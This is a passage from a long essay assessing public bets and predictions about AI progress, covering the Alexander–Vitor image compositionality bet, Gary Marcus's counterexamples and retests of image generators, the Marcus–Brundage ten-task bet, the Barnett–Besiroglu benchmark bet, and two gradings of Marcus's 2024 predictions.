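| **Prompts passed** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

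Alexander won the bet, but his original guess of a few months was far too optimistic. The programmer Simon Willison dates the launch of ChatGPT's new image feature to March 2025, 33 months after the bet began. Vitor conceded, but pointed out that he would have won with a two-year limit. The grades support this, since the best score Surge AI had given by June 2024 was two.

### What one success in ten shows

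The terms required only one correct picture in ten, so a model could be likely to pass a prompt even if it usually drew it wrong. If a model has a 20% chance of getting any one picture right, the chance that it gets all ten wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of passing the prompt. In general, if the chance of success on one picture is *p*, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

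The table shows how this affects the whole bet, assuming all five prompts are equally hard and each attempt is independent.

| Chance of getting one picture right | Chance of passing a prompt | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that got nine in ten pictures wrong would therefore probably have won. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly noted that Alexander needed only three correct pictures out of 50, or 6%.

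DALL-E 3 got nine of its ten cat images right but only two of its ten farmer images, and each prompt still counted as one pass. The bet therefore tested whether a model could sometimes draw a scene, not whether it could do so reliably.

Marcus had drawn this distinction before the bet's first results came in. In *Horse rides astronaut*, he discussed Imagen's repeated failure to draw a horse riding an astronaut. A Google scientist then showed that Imagen could draw the scene if the user asked in precisely the right way. Marcus concluded that the problem lay in how Imagen connected the words to the picture.

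GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. A model that got half its pictures right would pass all five prompts at the first attempt only about 3% of the time. The loose criterion therefore matters more for judging the earlier models than the final result. Alexander came to agree with the strict graders, writing that the earlier models had got some prompts right by coincidence.

### The motte-and-bailey charge

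Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2. But he accused Alexander of a motte and bailey, which means proving a modest claim and then asserting a much larger one. In Marcus's view, Alexander had shown that GPT-4o could draw five particular scenes and had then claimed that AI had mastered compositionality.

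As a counterexample, Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus wrote that he had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, "evident even to a teenager".

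Marcus's charge is partly fair. Alexander began his post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the bet's terms required much less. He also used the result to support his general view that real understanding is just matching deeper patterns. He cited Marcus's article on GPT-2 as an earlier example of a critic being wrong, so Marcus had good reason to respond.

But Alexander ended by admitting that GPT-4o had failed a harder prompt. He had asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. A raven with a key in its mouth was supposed to be on the fox's shoulder, but GPT-4o put it on a strange growth about an arm's length from the fox's neck. Marcus did not mention this admission in his reply.

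The bet was also a poor test of Vitor's claim. "Truly solving" compositionality would mean handling almost any clear description, and five short prompts cannot show that. After conceding, Vitor wrote that the examples had been "a bit too easy" and that he had underestimated progress, "but not by a lot". He still thought AI was very far from truly solving the problem.

Neither critic moved the goalposts in the strict sense. Vitor openly accepted the result, and Marcus had never agreed to the test. Marcus wrote that he had stayed out in 2022 because he thought it was "a stupid bet", since developers can train a model on any known problem without finding a general solution. He gave this reason only after the bet was over, but it fits his 2022 argument that kinds of failure matter more than particular questions.

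Marcus's new prompt also depended largely on unusual parts, such as extra heads or missing wheels, a category he had written about before. In December 2024, Marcus and Davis recalled that in autumn 2022 DALL-E 2 almost never followed instructions about the parts of objects, although by then it confused the relations between objects less often. Marcus had therefore not invented the category to avoid accepting GPT-4o's success.

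He also suspected contamination, since the five prompts had been public for three years. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten tested this by making up similar prompts. ChatGPT drew a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and an elephant in mascara talking to a pirate in a waiting room, and the people who had proposed these scenes were satisfied. GPT-4o also passed a prompt Marcus wrote, for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. GPT-4o therefore probably did not succeed on the original five prompts by memorizing them.

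One commenter suggested a better design for future bets. The two sides would agree on ten prompts, publish five chosen at random, and leave the other five with the judge until the deadline. Anyone could then follow the models' progress on the public prompts, but only the private ones would decide the bet.

### Retests of the critics' prompts

Marcus had published other failures two weeks earlier in *Image generation*, for which he tested Google's new Imagen 4 in June 2025. Imagen 4 failed all four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut, and in a scene with several coloured blocks it mixed up which properties belonged to which block. It also failed to draw a woman writing with her left hand while a watch on her right showed 3:20. Marcus found that OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his older prompts but also failed the one with the watch. When he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey,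 it drew the tree growing out of the monkey.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten tried altered versions of several of these prompts in ChatGPT. ChatGPT stacked the coloured blocks correctly and drew a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy. It made many mistakes with the woman and her watch, and at first it drew a rose bush growing out of a dog instead of on top of it. Another reader told o3 to plan and think carefully, and it got three of Marcus's five examples right on the first output.

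Marcus wrote in a comment that AI had only "kinda sorta" solved his "slightly harder image challenges". That seems about right for the summer of 2025, when ChatGPT could handle several of the scenes from his 2022 essay but still failed some of the newer ones.

The most systematic retest was *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), in which Marcus's collaborator Davis repeated 17 prompts that he had given ChatGPT in November 2024. ChatGPT had three attempts at each, and Davis told it what was wrong after each failure. It failed 11 of the 17 prompts in November and four of them eight months later.

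ChatGPT could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. It still could not replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's, and when Davis asked for a bicycle without wheels, it got the chain wrong. It also failed a new prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned.

Davis repeated the prompts that ChatGPT had passed before as well as those it had failed, so his comparison avoids the flaw he had found in Alexander's retest of GPT-3. The failure rate fell from 65% to 24% in a category where he and Marcus had seen little progress in 2022, which supports Alexander's expectation of continuing improvement. But Davis allowed three attempts and explained the mistakes, so his results show what ChatGPT can do with help rather than how often it gets a picture right the first time.

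Alexander and Marcus disagreed about why failures remained. Alexander compared GPT-4o to a person who hears a long prompt once and tries to remember all of it. He thought the problem would go away when a model could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue. Marcus blamed limitations inherent in LLMs.

Image generators also failed on some very short prompts, although they should fail mainly on long ones if Alexander is right. They kept drawing clocks and watches with the hands at ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements, whatever time people asked for. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that memory could not fully explain this.

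The mistake may instead come from a tendency to reproduce familiar pictures, which is closer to Marcus's view. But the mistake does not show that ChatGPT misunderstood the request. Another commenter asked ChatGPT to write code for a diagram of a watch showing 3:20. The diagram was still wrong, but the accompanying text made clear that it was meant to show 3:20.

### Marcus's prediction and the image generators of 2026

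Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander a new bet. He predicted that counterexamples like his would "still be easy to find at the end of 2027".

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026), it was the company's first image model with "thinking capabilities" and could double-check its output. This resembles the checking Alexander had thought would help. Willison posted an Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, which goes well beyond Marcus's best-known example.

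Labelled diagrams improved too. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* describes a 2025 test in which a user asked GPT-5 for a possum with five labelled body parts, and it got four of the labels wrong. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus examined a bicycle that Images 2.0 had drawn and labelled. He found it better than the examples he had shown before, but it still had several errors, including a large rear gear labelled as a brake and a spoke label that pointed to blank space.

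Marcus then asked for a tall tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers, saying he wanted to make the test harder. Images 2.0 put the rear derailleur, which moves the chain between gears, inside the back wheel. He admitted the average person could not complete this task either, but said anyone who knew bicycles would see the problems immediately.

The bicycle mistake is weak support for Marcus's prediction, because noticing it takes some knowledge of bicycles, and in 2025 he had described his counterexamples as obvious to a teenager. He did not repeat the prompt with five figures on a stage in that post, so it does not show whether Images 2.0 could pass it.

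A better example for Marcus comes from Will Keleher, who asks every new image generator for the silhouette of a spider without its left front leg. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* reports that the model removed the wrong leg and, when he tried to correct this, drew a spider with five legs and a small piece of another. *Nano Banana 2 Partially Passes the Seven-legged Spider Test* reports that Google's model drew all eight legs, though the accompanying text acknowledged the mistake. A child could see what is wrong with these spiders, and the prompt is too short for Alexander's comparison with memory to explain the failure.

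*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 5,250 prompts with images from six leading models, and reports that image generators still struggle with prompts that need several objects, accurate counts or particular positions. *CCG Diffusion*, published in October 2026, offers a method for reducing errors such as one object's colour spreading to another. But it builds on open models such as Sana, so it is weaker evidence of problems in the best commercial products.

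These products are also changing quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, and Willison (2026) noted that it was better at following instructions over several turns, the kind of exchange in which Keleher's corrections had gone wrong.

Marcus gave his prediction a date but no clear criterion for judging it. He did not say how many failures someone must find, how long they may search or how many prompts they may try. His own search, which found six failures in under an hour, could serve as a standard, but like his offer to break GPT-4 within a day, it counts only failures. His prediction could therefore come true even if image generators become as reliable as Alexander expects, unless testers also count the pictures that the models get right.

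## Tasks named as tests of general intelligence, from 2014 to the Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus's prediction about image generators had no clear criterion, but he has been more specific about general intelligence. From 2014 on, he published several lists of tasks that he thought AI could not do, and in December 2024 he and Miles Brundage bet on ten such tasks. Comparing the lists shows whether he demanded more as AI improved.

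### The comprehension challenge

In June 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa convinced a third of the judges in a Turing test that it was human. Marcus called this "kind of a gullibility test" in an interview on WKNO FM (2014). He proposed instead that a machine watch a YouTube video or a television programme, such as an episode of *Breaking Bad*, and answer questions about it.

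Marcus had made this proposal in the New Yorker and later quoted it in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*. The program would have to cope with "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video". Vice's *Forget the Turing Test We Need a Turing Championship* quoted him as also including films and books that "haven't already been summarized on the web". The film and novel tasks in his later lists therefore date back to his original proposal, as does the rule against relying on other people's summaries.

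Paritosh and Marcus (2016) turned the idea into a detailed test in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*. They imagined giving a system a newly released spy thriller, then asking it which character leaked the secrets or why the protagonist flew to Moscow.

To produce the questions, they designed a game for three people. The reader and the judge have the book, but the guesser does not. In each round the reader and the guesser answer the same question, and the judge tries to tell from their answers which of them has the book. The guesser sees all the answers and gradually learns the story. The game ends when further questions no longer help the judge, and by then the questions should cover most of what a person would learn from the book.

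Paritosh and Marcus found it hard to imagine an adequate general AI that understood such material less well than an average person. This makes comprehension necessary for general intelligence, but a system that passes the test might still not be generally intelligent.

Marcus and two colleagues first looked for a single replacement for the Turing test, but soon decided that no one test would be enough, "just as there is no single test of athletic prowess". In January 2015, four years before GPT-2, they met with about 50 researchers in Texas to plan a competition with multiple events.

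### Five tasks for Elon Musk

In May 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said he was happy with this definition.

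Marcus then adapted a list he had written with Davis. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert;
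- take any proof from the mathematical literature and convert it into a form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that others had added to the stake, but Musk did not respond.

It is not entirely clear what Marcus thought three successes would prove. In his letter he said he wanted to "operationalize" AGI, that is, make its definition testable, which suggests that three successes would be enough. But Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that AI would have to pass at least three "to really say that AGI had been achieved", which makes three a minimum.

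In June 2024 Marcus added a note that a single system would have to do all three tasks, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". This made the test harder, but he labelled and dated the change, the requirement follows from the word "general", and nobody had accepted the bet.

### The lists of April 2024

Musk made a stronger claim in April 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. He reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, had offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk did not respond to either offer.

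Musk's claim was so broad that Marcus could win with a single example of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. A few days later, Marcus listed 14 tasks he thought were beyond AI at the time. He wrote that AI might manage some of them by the end of 2025, but he doubted it would manage them all.

Ordinary people can do 11 of the tasks. Seven are physical, such as cleaning an unfamiliar home or babysitting. The other four are following a film, learning a new video game, writing biographies and obituaries, and writing legal briefs. Marcus said only some of the most skilled people can do the remaining three tasks, which are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

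These last three work less well as tests of AGI than they did in an argument with someone who had predicted AI smarter than any human, because most people could not pass them.

### The bet with Brundage

Marcus and Brundage announced their bet on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose ten tasks from the 2022 and 2024 lists:

1. Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
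2. Read new mainstream novels without reading reviews, and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert.
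7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

If AI can do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

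A panel of judges chosen jointly by Marcus and Brundage will decide the result. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months if necessary. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

This means AI could pass a task that nobody has tried it on, for instance because no company would profit from it. The rule helps Brundage, but the judges will find it hard to apply to scientific discovery. They can question a system about a new novel, but they cannot easily tell whether it could make a great discovery that it has not made.

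Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the tasks would be "strong evidence" that AI had achieved the "general" part of AGI. This is much closer to a sufficient condition than anything Marcus said about his questions for GPT-3. If a system does eight and he still denies it is general, his critics could fairly accuse him of moving the goalposts, unless he admits he misjudged the test.

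### What changed between the lists

The table compares the lists.

| Task | 2014–2016 | May 2022 | April 2024 | December 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films and video | Answer questions about any video | Say accurately what is going on | Follow twists, know when to laugh, summarize without spoilers or inventions | Combines 2022 and April 2024 |
| Novels | Answer questions about books with no online summary | Go beyond the literal text | Not listed | Similar to 2022, with new novels and no reviews |
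| Cooking | Not listed | Be a competent cook in any kitchen | Make coffee or breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen | Dropped |
| Other physical tasks | Not listed | Not listed | Six tasks, including driving and babysitting | Dropped |
| 10,000 lines of code | Not listed | Included | Not listed | Same as 2022 |
| Converting proofs | Not listed | Any proof in the literature | Not listed | Same at first, then narrowed |
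| Biographies and obituaries | Not listed | Not listed | Included | Short ones, later defined by New York Times obituaries |
| Video games and legal briefs | Not listed | Not listed | Included | Same as April 2024 |
| Prize-calibre books, screenplays and discoveries | Not listed | Not listed | Included | Little or no human help allowed |

The bet was harder than the 2022 offer. The pass mark rose from three tasks in five to eight in ten, and the deadline moved from 2029 to the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage also added six tasks, three of which only exceptional people can do.

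Marcus and Brundage made the bet easier by dropping the physical tasks, which were half of the April 2024 list. They said they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and that Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

Marcus and Brundage also explained that the list mixes ordinary and exceptional abilities because they had taken it from two essays, one about AGI and the other about AI as capable as leading humans. They did not explain why the pass mark had risen, but Brundage agreed to the higher mark and also gave Marcus long odds.

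Two amendments followed. Under the first, the biographies and obituaries should match New York Times obituaries in length and quality.

The second change made the mathematics task easier. A published proof often relies on earlier results that nobody has put into a form software can check, so a system might have to convert much of a field before it could start on the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task and discussed them with Davis, who had devised it. The amended test uses only proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to such results with a limited amount of extra reading. Marcus and Brundage have not yet set that limit.

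To pass, an AI program must convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. This is still strict. If a program has a 95% chance of success on each paper, and the results are independent, it has about a 36% chance of passing. Even at 99% per paper, it would fail about one time in five.

None of these changes is goalpost-moving in the strict sense, because no system had passed the 2022 test when Marcus agreed to a different one. The deadline for the 2022 predictions is also still 2029. If one system can do three of the five original tasks by then, Marcus cannot fairly object that the system has not won a Pulitzer.

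### What the odds imply

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. If *p* is his chance of winning, the bet is worth taking when 2,000*p* is greater than 20,000(1 − *p*). He breaks even when *p* is 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even with only a 9% chance of winning, so readers can infer little about his confidence from his accepting these odds. Marcus and Brundage warned readers about this in an update.

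Both men also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the bet mainly decides who chooses the charities. If Brundage would have given $20,000 to his favourite charity anyway, winning adds $2,000 to that, while losing lets Marcus choose where the $20,000 goes. Brundage still needs a 91% chance of winning to break even if he sees no value in Marcus's choice. If he thinks Marcus would also choose a good charity, he loses less and could reasonably bet with less confidence.

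The pass mark of eight tasks out of ten makes 91% a very high figure. For Brundage to win, AI must do at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, because there are only seven others. If it does exactly one of the three, it must also do all seven others. If it does two, it can fail one of the others, and if it does all three, it can fail two.

If AI had a 95% chance on each of the seven easier tasks and a 50% chance on each of the three hardest, and the results were independent, Brundage would win about 74% of the time. To reach 91% with the same chance on every task, he would need about 89% on each, including the Nobel-calibre discoveries. The results are not independent, because a system that can do one task is more likely to be able to do others, but the calculation shows how confident Brundage would have to be to justify the odds.

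Forecasters were much less confident than Brundage. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. At those odds, Brundage's expected loss would be about $16,000.

The same page showed a 96% forecast that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, which is close to the pass mark he had offered Musk. Forecasters expected Marcus to win the new bet and probably to be wrong about the old one. These forecasts are consistent because the later bet has an earlier deadline and a much higher pass mark.

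### The ten tasks in late 2026

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 2 September that the number of tasks on the list that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Musk had just predicted that AI would be superhuman at all digital work by the end of 2027. Marcus again offered him a million-dollar bet and again got no response.

Taylor, an outside assessor, rated AI only slightly higher at the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but could not do as many as four of the ten. Taylor also recorded that Brundage, in 2025, expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by "very roughly" the end of 2027.

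AI has since made its clearest progress on converting proofs. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean is a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, described another AI-made Lean proof, about a theory physicists use to describe forces between particles. OpenAI had chosen the physicists who affirmed the Lean version and had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

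Both of these are new proofs, but task 10 is about converting proofs already in the literature. A closer example comes from the notebooks of the logician Kurt Gödel. Linford (2026), in *Claude unlocks Gödel's notebooks as research gates give way*, reported that Claude had read transcriptions of 1,009 pages in days and found 663 theorems. One proof it reconstructed passed a computer check.

The report does not give the number of attempts, so one success in 663 theorems does not show how often Claude would succeed. But a system that can produce millions of lines of checked mathematics can probably convert many ordinary papers, especially with $1 million of computing. Task 10 therefore looks within reach, although no one has yet tested whether a program can get 20 out of 20. Marcus put the number at approximately zero before any of this news came out.

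Whether AI can do the coding task depends on how reliable it must be. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses software tasks whose results are easy to check. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some of these tasks that would take a person years. For a 90% success rate, it puts the limit at hours or days of human work. AI now attempts projects well over ten thousand lines long, but Marcus requires the code to be bug-free and the system to produce it reliably.

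Marcus's video game task, which requires a system to learn almost any new video game within hours, may be harder. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which AI plays a complex board game and tries to improve with experience, and the results suggested that it struggles to improve. This counts against Brundage, although one board game is only indirect evidence.

Novels are probably easier for current models than films, because *Humanity's First Exam* found that these models still make most of their simple mistakes when they interpret images. With biographies, obituaries and legal briefs, the difficulty is avoiding fabrication. Marcus still gave "not make stuff up" as an example of something people can usually do and machines struggle with.

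There is less evidence that AI can produce prize-calibre writing. *hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions in August 2026, judged that AI clearly could not write an outstanding text adventure game with at least ten hours of play from a one-paragraph prompt. Writing a good game differs from writing a novel or screenplay, but it also takes long, original and coherent storytelling.

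Scientific discovery is now Brundage's best chance among the three hardest tasks. A judge could count the proofs of 2026 as Nobel-calibre work, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. But the task also requires the discoveries to be "paradigm-shifting" and made with little or no human help. Solving a famous problem does not necessarily change how a field works, and the Riemann proof had a human co-author.

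Marcus's count of zero now looks too low, at least for what is feasible, but he is still more likely to win the bet. Even if the judges accept the discovery task, AI must also do all seven of the easier tasks or produce prize-calibre writing in the roughly 13 months left.

### Are the tasks vague or superhuman?

Readers made both complaints as soon as Marcus and Brundage announced the bet. Some thought writing a Pulitzer-calibre book or making a Nobel-calibre discovery would show much more than AGI. One told Marcus, "You probably got a good deal there Gary."

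Marcus and Brundage had acknowledged that four of the tasks were at the limits of the most proficient humans, and Brundage accepted them anyway. But the complaint still limits what the result can show. If AI does eight tasks, it will be hard to deny that it is general. Marcus will win if it does only the seven easier ones, even though the system may have wider abilities than any living person. That would refute Brundage's forecast without showing that AI lacks general intelligence.

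Readers also pointed out that several tasks are vague. In comments on Marcus and Brundage's announcement, they noted that ten thousand lines of an operating system kernel are much harder to write than ten thousand lines of a blogging website, and that some programming languages express far more per line than others. A commenter on Marcus's 2022 letter wrote that a written proof may leave out so much that a system could produce a different valid proof from the same description, and that it is unclear whether this should count.

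Another reader noted that people who had seen *The Sound of Music* several times still disagreed about whether viewers are meant to see the Baroness as a Nazi sympathizer. One of the bettors replied that the judges had broad discretion, and that nobody expected machines to be "magic" where filmmakers had left something ambiguous. He would accept an answer explaining that the question was hard to settle and giving reasons on each side.

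This reply works well for ambiguous films, since a sensible judge can tell a thoughtful answer from an evasive one, but it helps less with the pass mark. A reader warned that the bet was "open to cherry picking", because a system might write one brief with no invented cases and then invent several in the next. The film task has no set number of films, and the tasks on briefs and biographies have no set number of documents. Only the mathematics task has both a number of attempts and a required score.

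The judges could solve much of this by publishing similar rules for the other tasks before they see any results. They could, for example, choose 20 new films and say how many a system must understand. If they wait until the end of 2027, the losing side may suspect that they chose the standard to fit the outcome.

### A bet with measurable thresholds

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried a more precise approach in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, naming seven events and betting that no more than one would happen by a set date. They thought another writer was far too high in putting the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%.

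| Area | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
| Computing | A training run of more than 10³⁰ calculations, or one using hardware worth $1 billion |
| School mathematics | Over 90% on the MATH problem set without a calculator |
| Programming | Over 80% on competition-level problems in the APPS test, with one attempt each |
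| Olympiad mathematics | A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Housework | A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably, at close to human speed |
| Driving | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles for Tesla's self-driving software |

They also wrote detailed rules for deciding whether each event had happened. The dishwashing robot, for instance, had to make errors in fewer than 1% of tests, and its developers had to report how often it failed. If the bettors disagreed about a robot, they would email the paper or video's first author to ask whether the robot met the conditions.

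Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning the second bet to break even, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

One reader objected that the offer did not really test the claim it answered, because someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving soon can reasonably refuse an even bet on it. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should think them much more likely than that.

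A large improvement on MATH in 2022 cut Barnett's estimate of his chance of winning the bet by 2026 to about 50%. He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Not all the results were in by then, but later progress supports the concessions. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, as *hurtling through 2026* notes.

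Barnett explained why he had been wrong. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of difficult competition problems. When he looked at it himself, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine calculation. The best earlier score, 6.9%, had also come from a version of GPT-2, so it was weak evidence of what the larger models of 2022 could do. He found that APPS accepted some incorrect programs, and that the existing trend in computing would have met the $1 billion condition in time. His dishwashing prediction was the only one he still thought was fundamentally right.

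Barnett never said that passing these tests would amount to AGI. When he made the bet, he wrote that he expected AI to pass each of them well before AGI arrived. He did decide that a test was easy after AI did well on it, which can sound like goalpost-moving, and at first he even said that the main lesson was about the test and not about language models. But he also admitted his mistakes and changed his forecasts, moving his median date for AI to transform human life radically from about 2070 to 2047.

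Barnett and Besiroglu's thresholds made it fairly easy to see who was winning, and both men could concede without waiting for judges. But a precise test score can measure something less important than the test's name suggests, as Barnett discovered with MATH. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks closer to what people mean by intelligence, but they will need judges to decide what counts as success. They also left out robotics, where Barnett still thought he had been right, and this probably helped Brundage.

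## Marcus's seven predictions for 2024 and two ways of grading them

Marcus's predictions for 2024 were much vaguer than Barnett and Besiroglu's thresholds. On 10 March that year he posted seven of them on Twitter:

1. 7–10 GPT-4 level models
2. No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)
3. Price wars
4. Very little moat for anyone
5. No robust solution to hallucinations
6. Modest lasting corporate adoption
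7. Modest profits, split 7–10 ways

A moat is an advantage that protects a company from its competitors. Hallucinations are false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact.

At the turn of the year, Marcus (2025) judged all seven predictions "pretty much right on the money" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. He allowed a possible qualification for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. Later in 2025 he asked Oliver Habryka to critique the list, and Habryka gave it 3.25 out of 7.

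### How Habryka reached 3.25

Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version looked more accurate in hindsight. This makes the grader think about what would have made the prediction wrong, which is useful when the wording is vague enough to fit many outcomes.

| Prediction | Habryka's opposite | Marcus's grade | Habryka's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | Fewer than seven, or more than ten | Right | 0.35 |
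| No massive advance | There was a massive advance | Right, with a possible asterisk | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies do not often have to cut prices to compete | Right | 1 |
| Very little moat | Leading companies can make a lot of money without worrying much about competition | Right | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | None written | Right | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Close to zero, or among the fastest of any technology in US history | Right | 0 |
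| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high returns, with very few or very many companies making most of the profit | Right | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **3.25** |

Habryka gave numerical scores to only three predictions (0.35, 0.8 and 0.1). The scores add up to his total if the two predictions he called true count as 1 each and the two he called false count as 0. He thought someone could reasonably argue for four out of seven, but that five would be "seriously stretching things".

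The two totals differ by 3.75 points, and 2.9 of those points come from the predictions about a massive advance, adoption and profits. The grade for each of these three depends heavily on what Marcus's words meant.

### Did "massive advance" mean GPT-5?

OpenAI did not release a model called GPT-5 in 2024, but it did release o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A more powerful version, o1-pro, followed in December, and OpenAI published o3's test results before the end of the year. Habryka considered reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the invention of the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, so he marked the prediction false.

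Marcus objected to this grade more than to any other. He replied that he had named GPT-5 as an "explicit specific yardstick" and that Habryka had given him no credit for it. Habryka's opposite of the prediction did leave out the words in brackets.

Those words can be read as a definition of a massive advance or as the most likely example of one. One reader of the exchange favoured the second interpretation, under which the prediction could be true if GPT-5 came out and was bad, and false if some other massive advance came out instead. Another reader pointed out that Marcus's interpretation makes the result depend on branding. If OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, the same technology would have made a correct prediction false. This reader leaned towards Habryka's view but thought half credit would also be reasonable.

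Marcus did not define his terms in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, an essay he published on the same day as the list, but he returned to the subject before o1 existed. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, from April, he wrote that none of the latest models was "clearly and decisively ahead" of GPT-4, in contrast to the huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In *GPT-4o hot take*, from May, he wrote that each day without a "GPT-5 level model" from OpenAI or any competitor was evidence of diminishing returns. He therefore meant a level of ability, which a model with another name could have reached.

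It is harder to say whether the reasoning models reached that level. In April, Marcus had argued that progress was slowing, partly because GPT-4 Turbo was only modestly better than GPT-4 at Connections, a New York Times word puzzle. A reader later tested o1-pro on Connections and reported a great improvement. A pseudonymous user of the social network Nostr, lhl, graded four of the seven predictions. lhl also marked this one wrong and described o3's test results as "out of this world".

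A reader called robo, however, was surprised to agree with Marcus on almost all of the predictions, and remembered 2024 as a year of growing doubt about progress in LLMs. Another reader suspected that OpenAI had released the reasoning models to distract investors because it had no good successor to GPT-4. Newport similarly argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that these models did better on particular benchmarks but didn't bring the large practical leaps of earlier generations.

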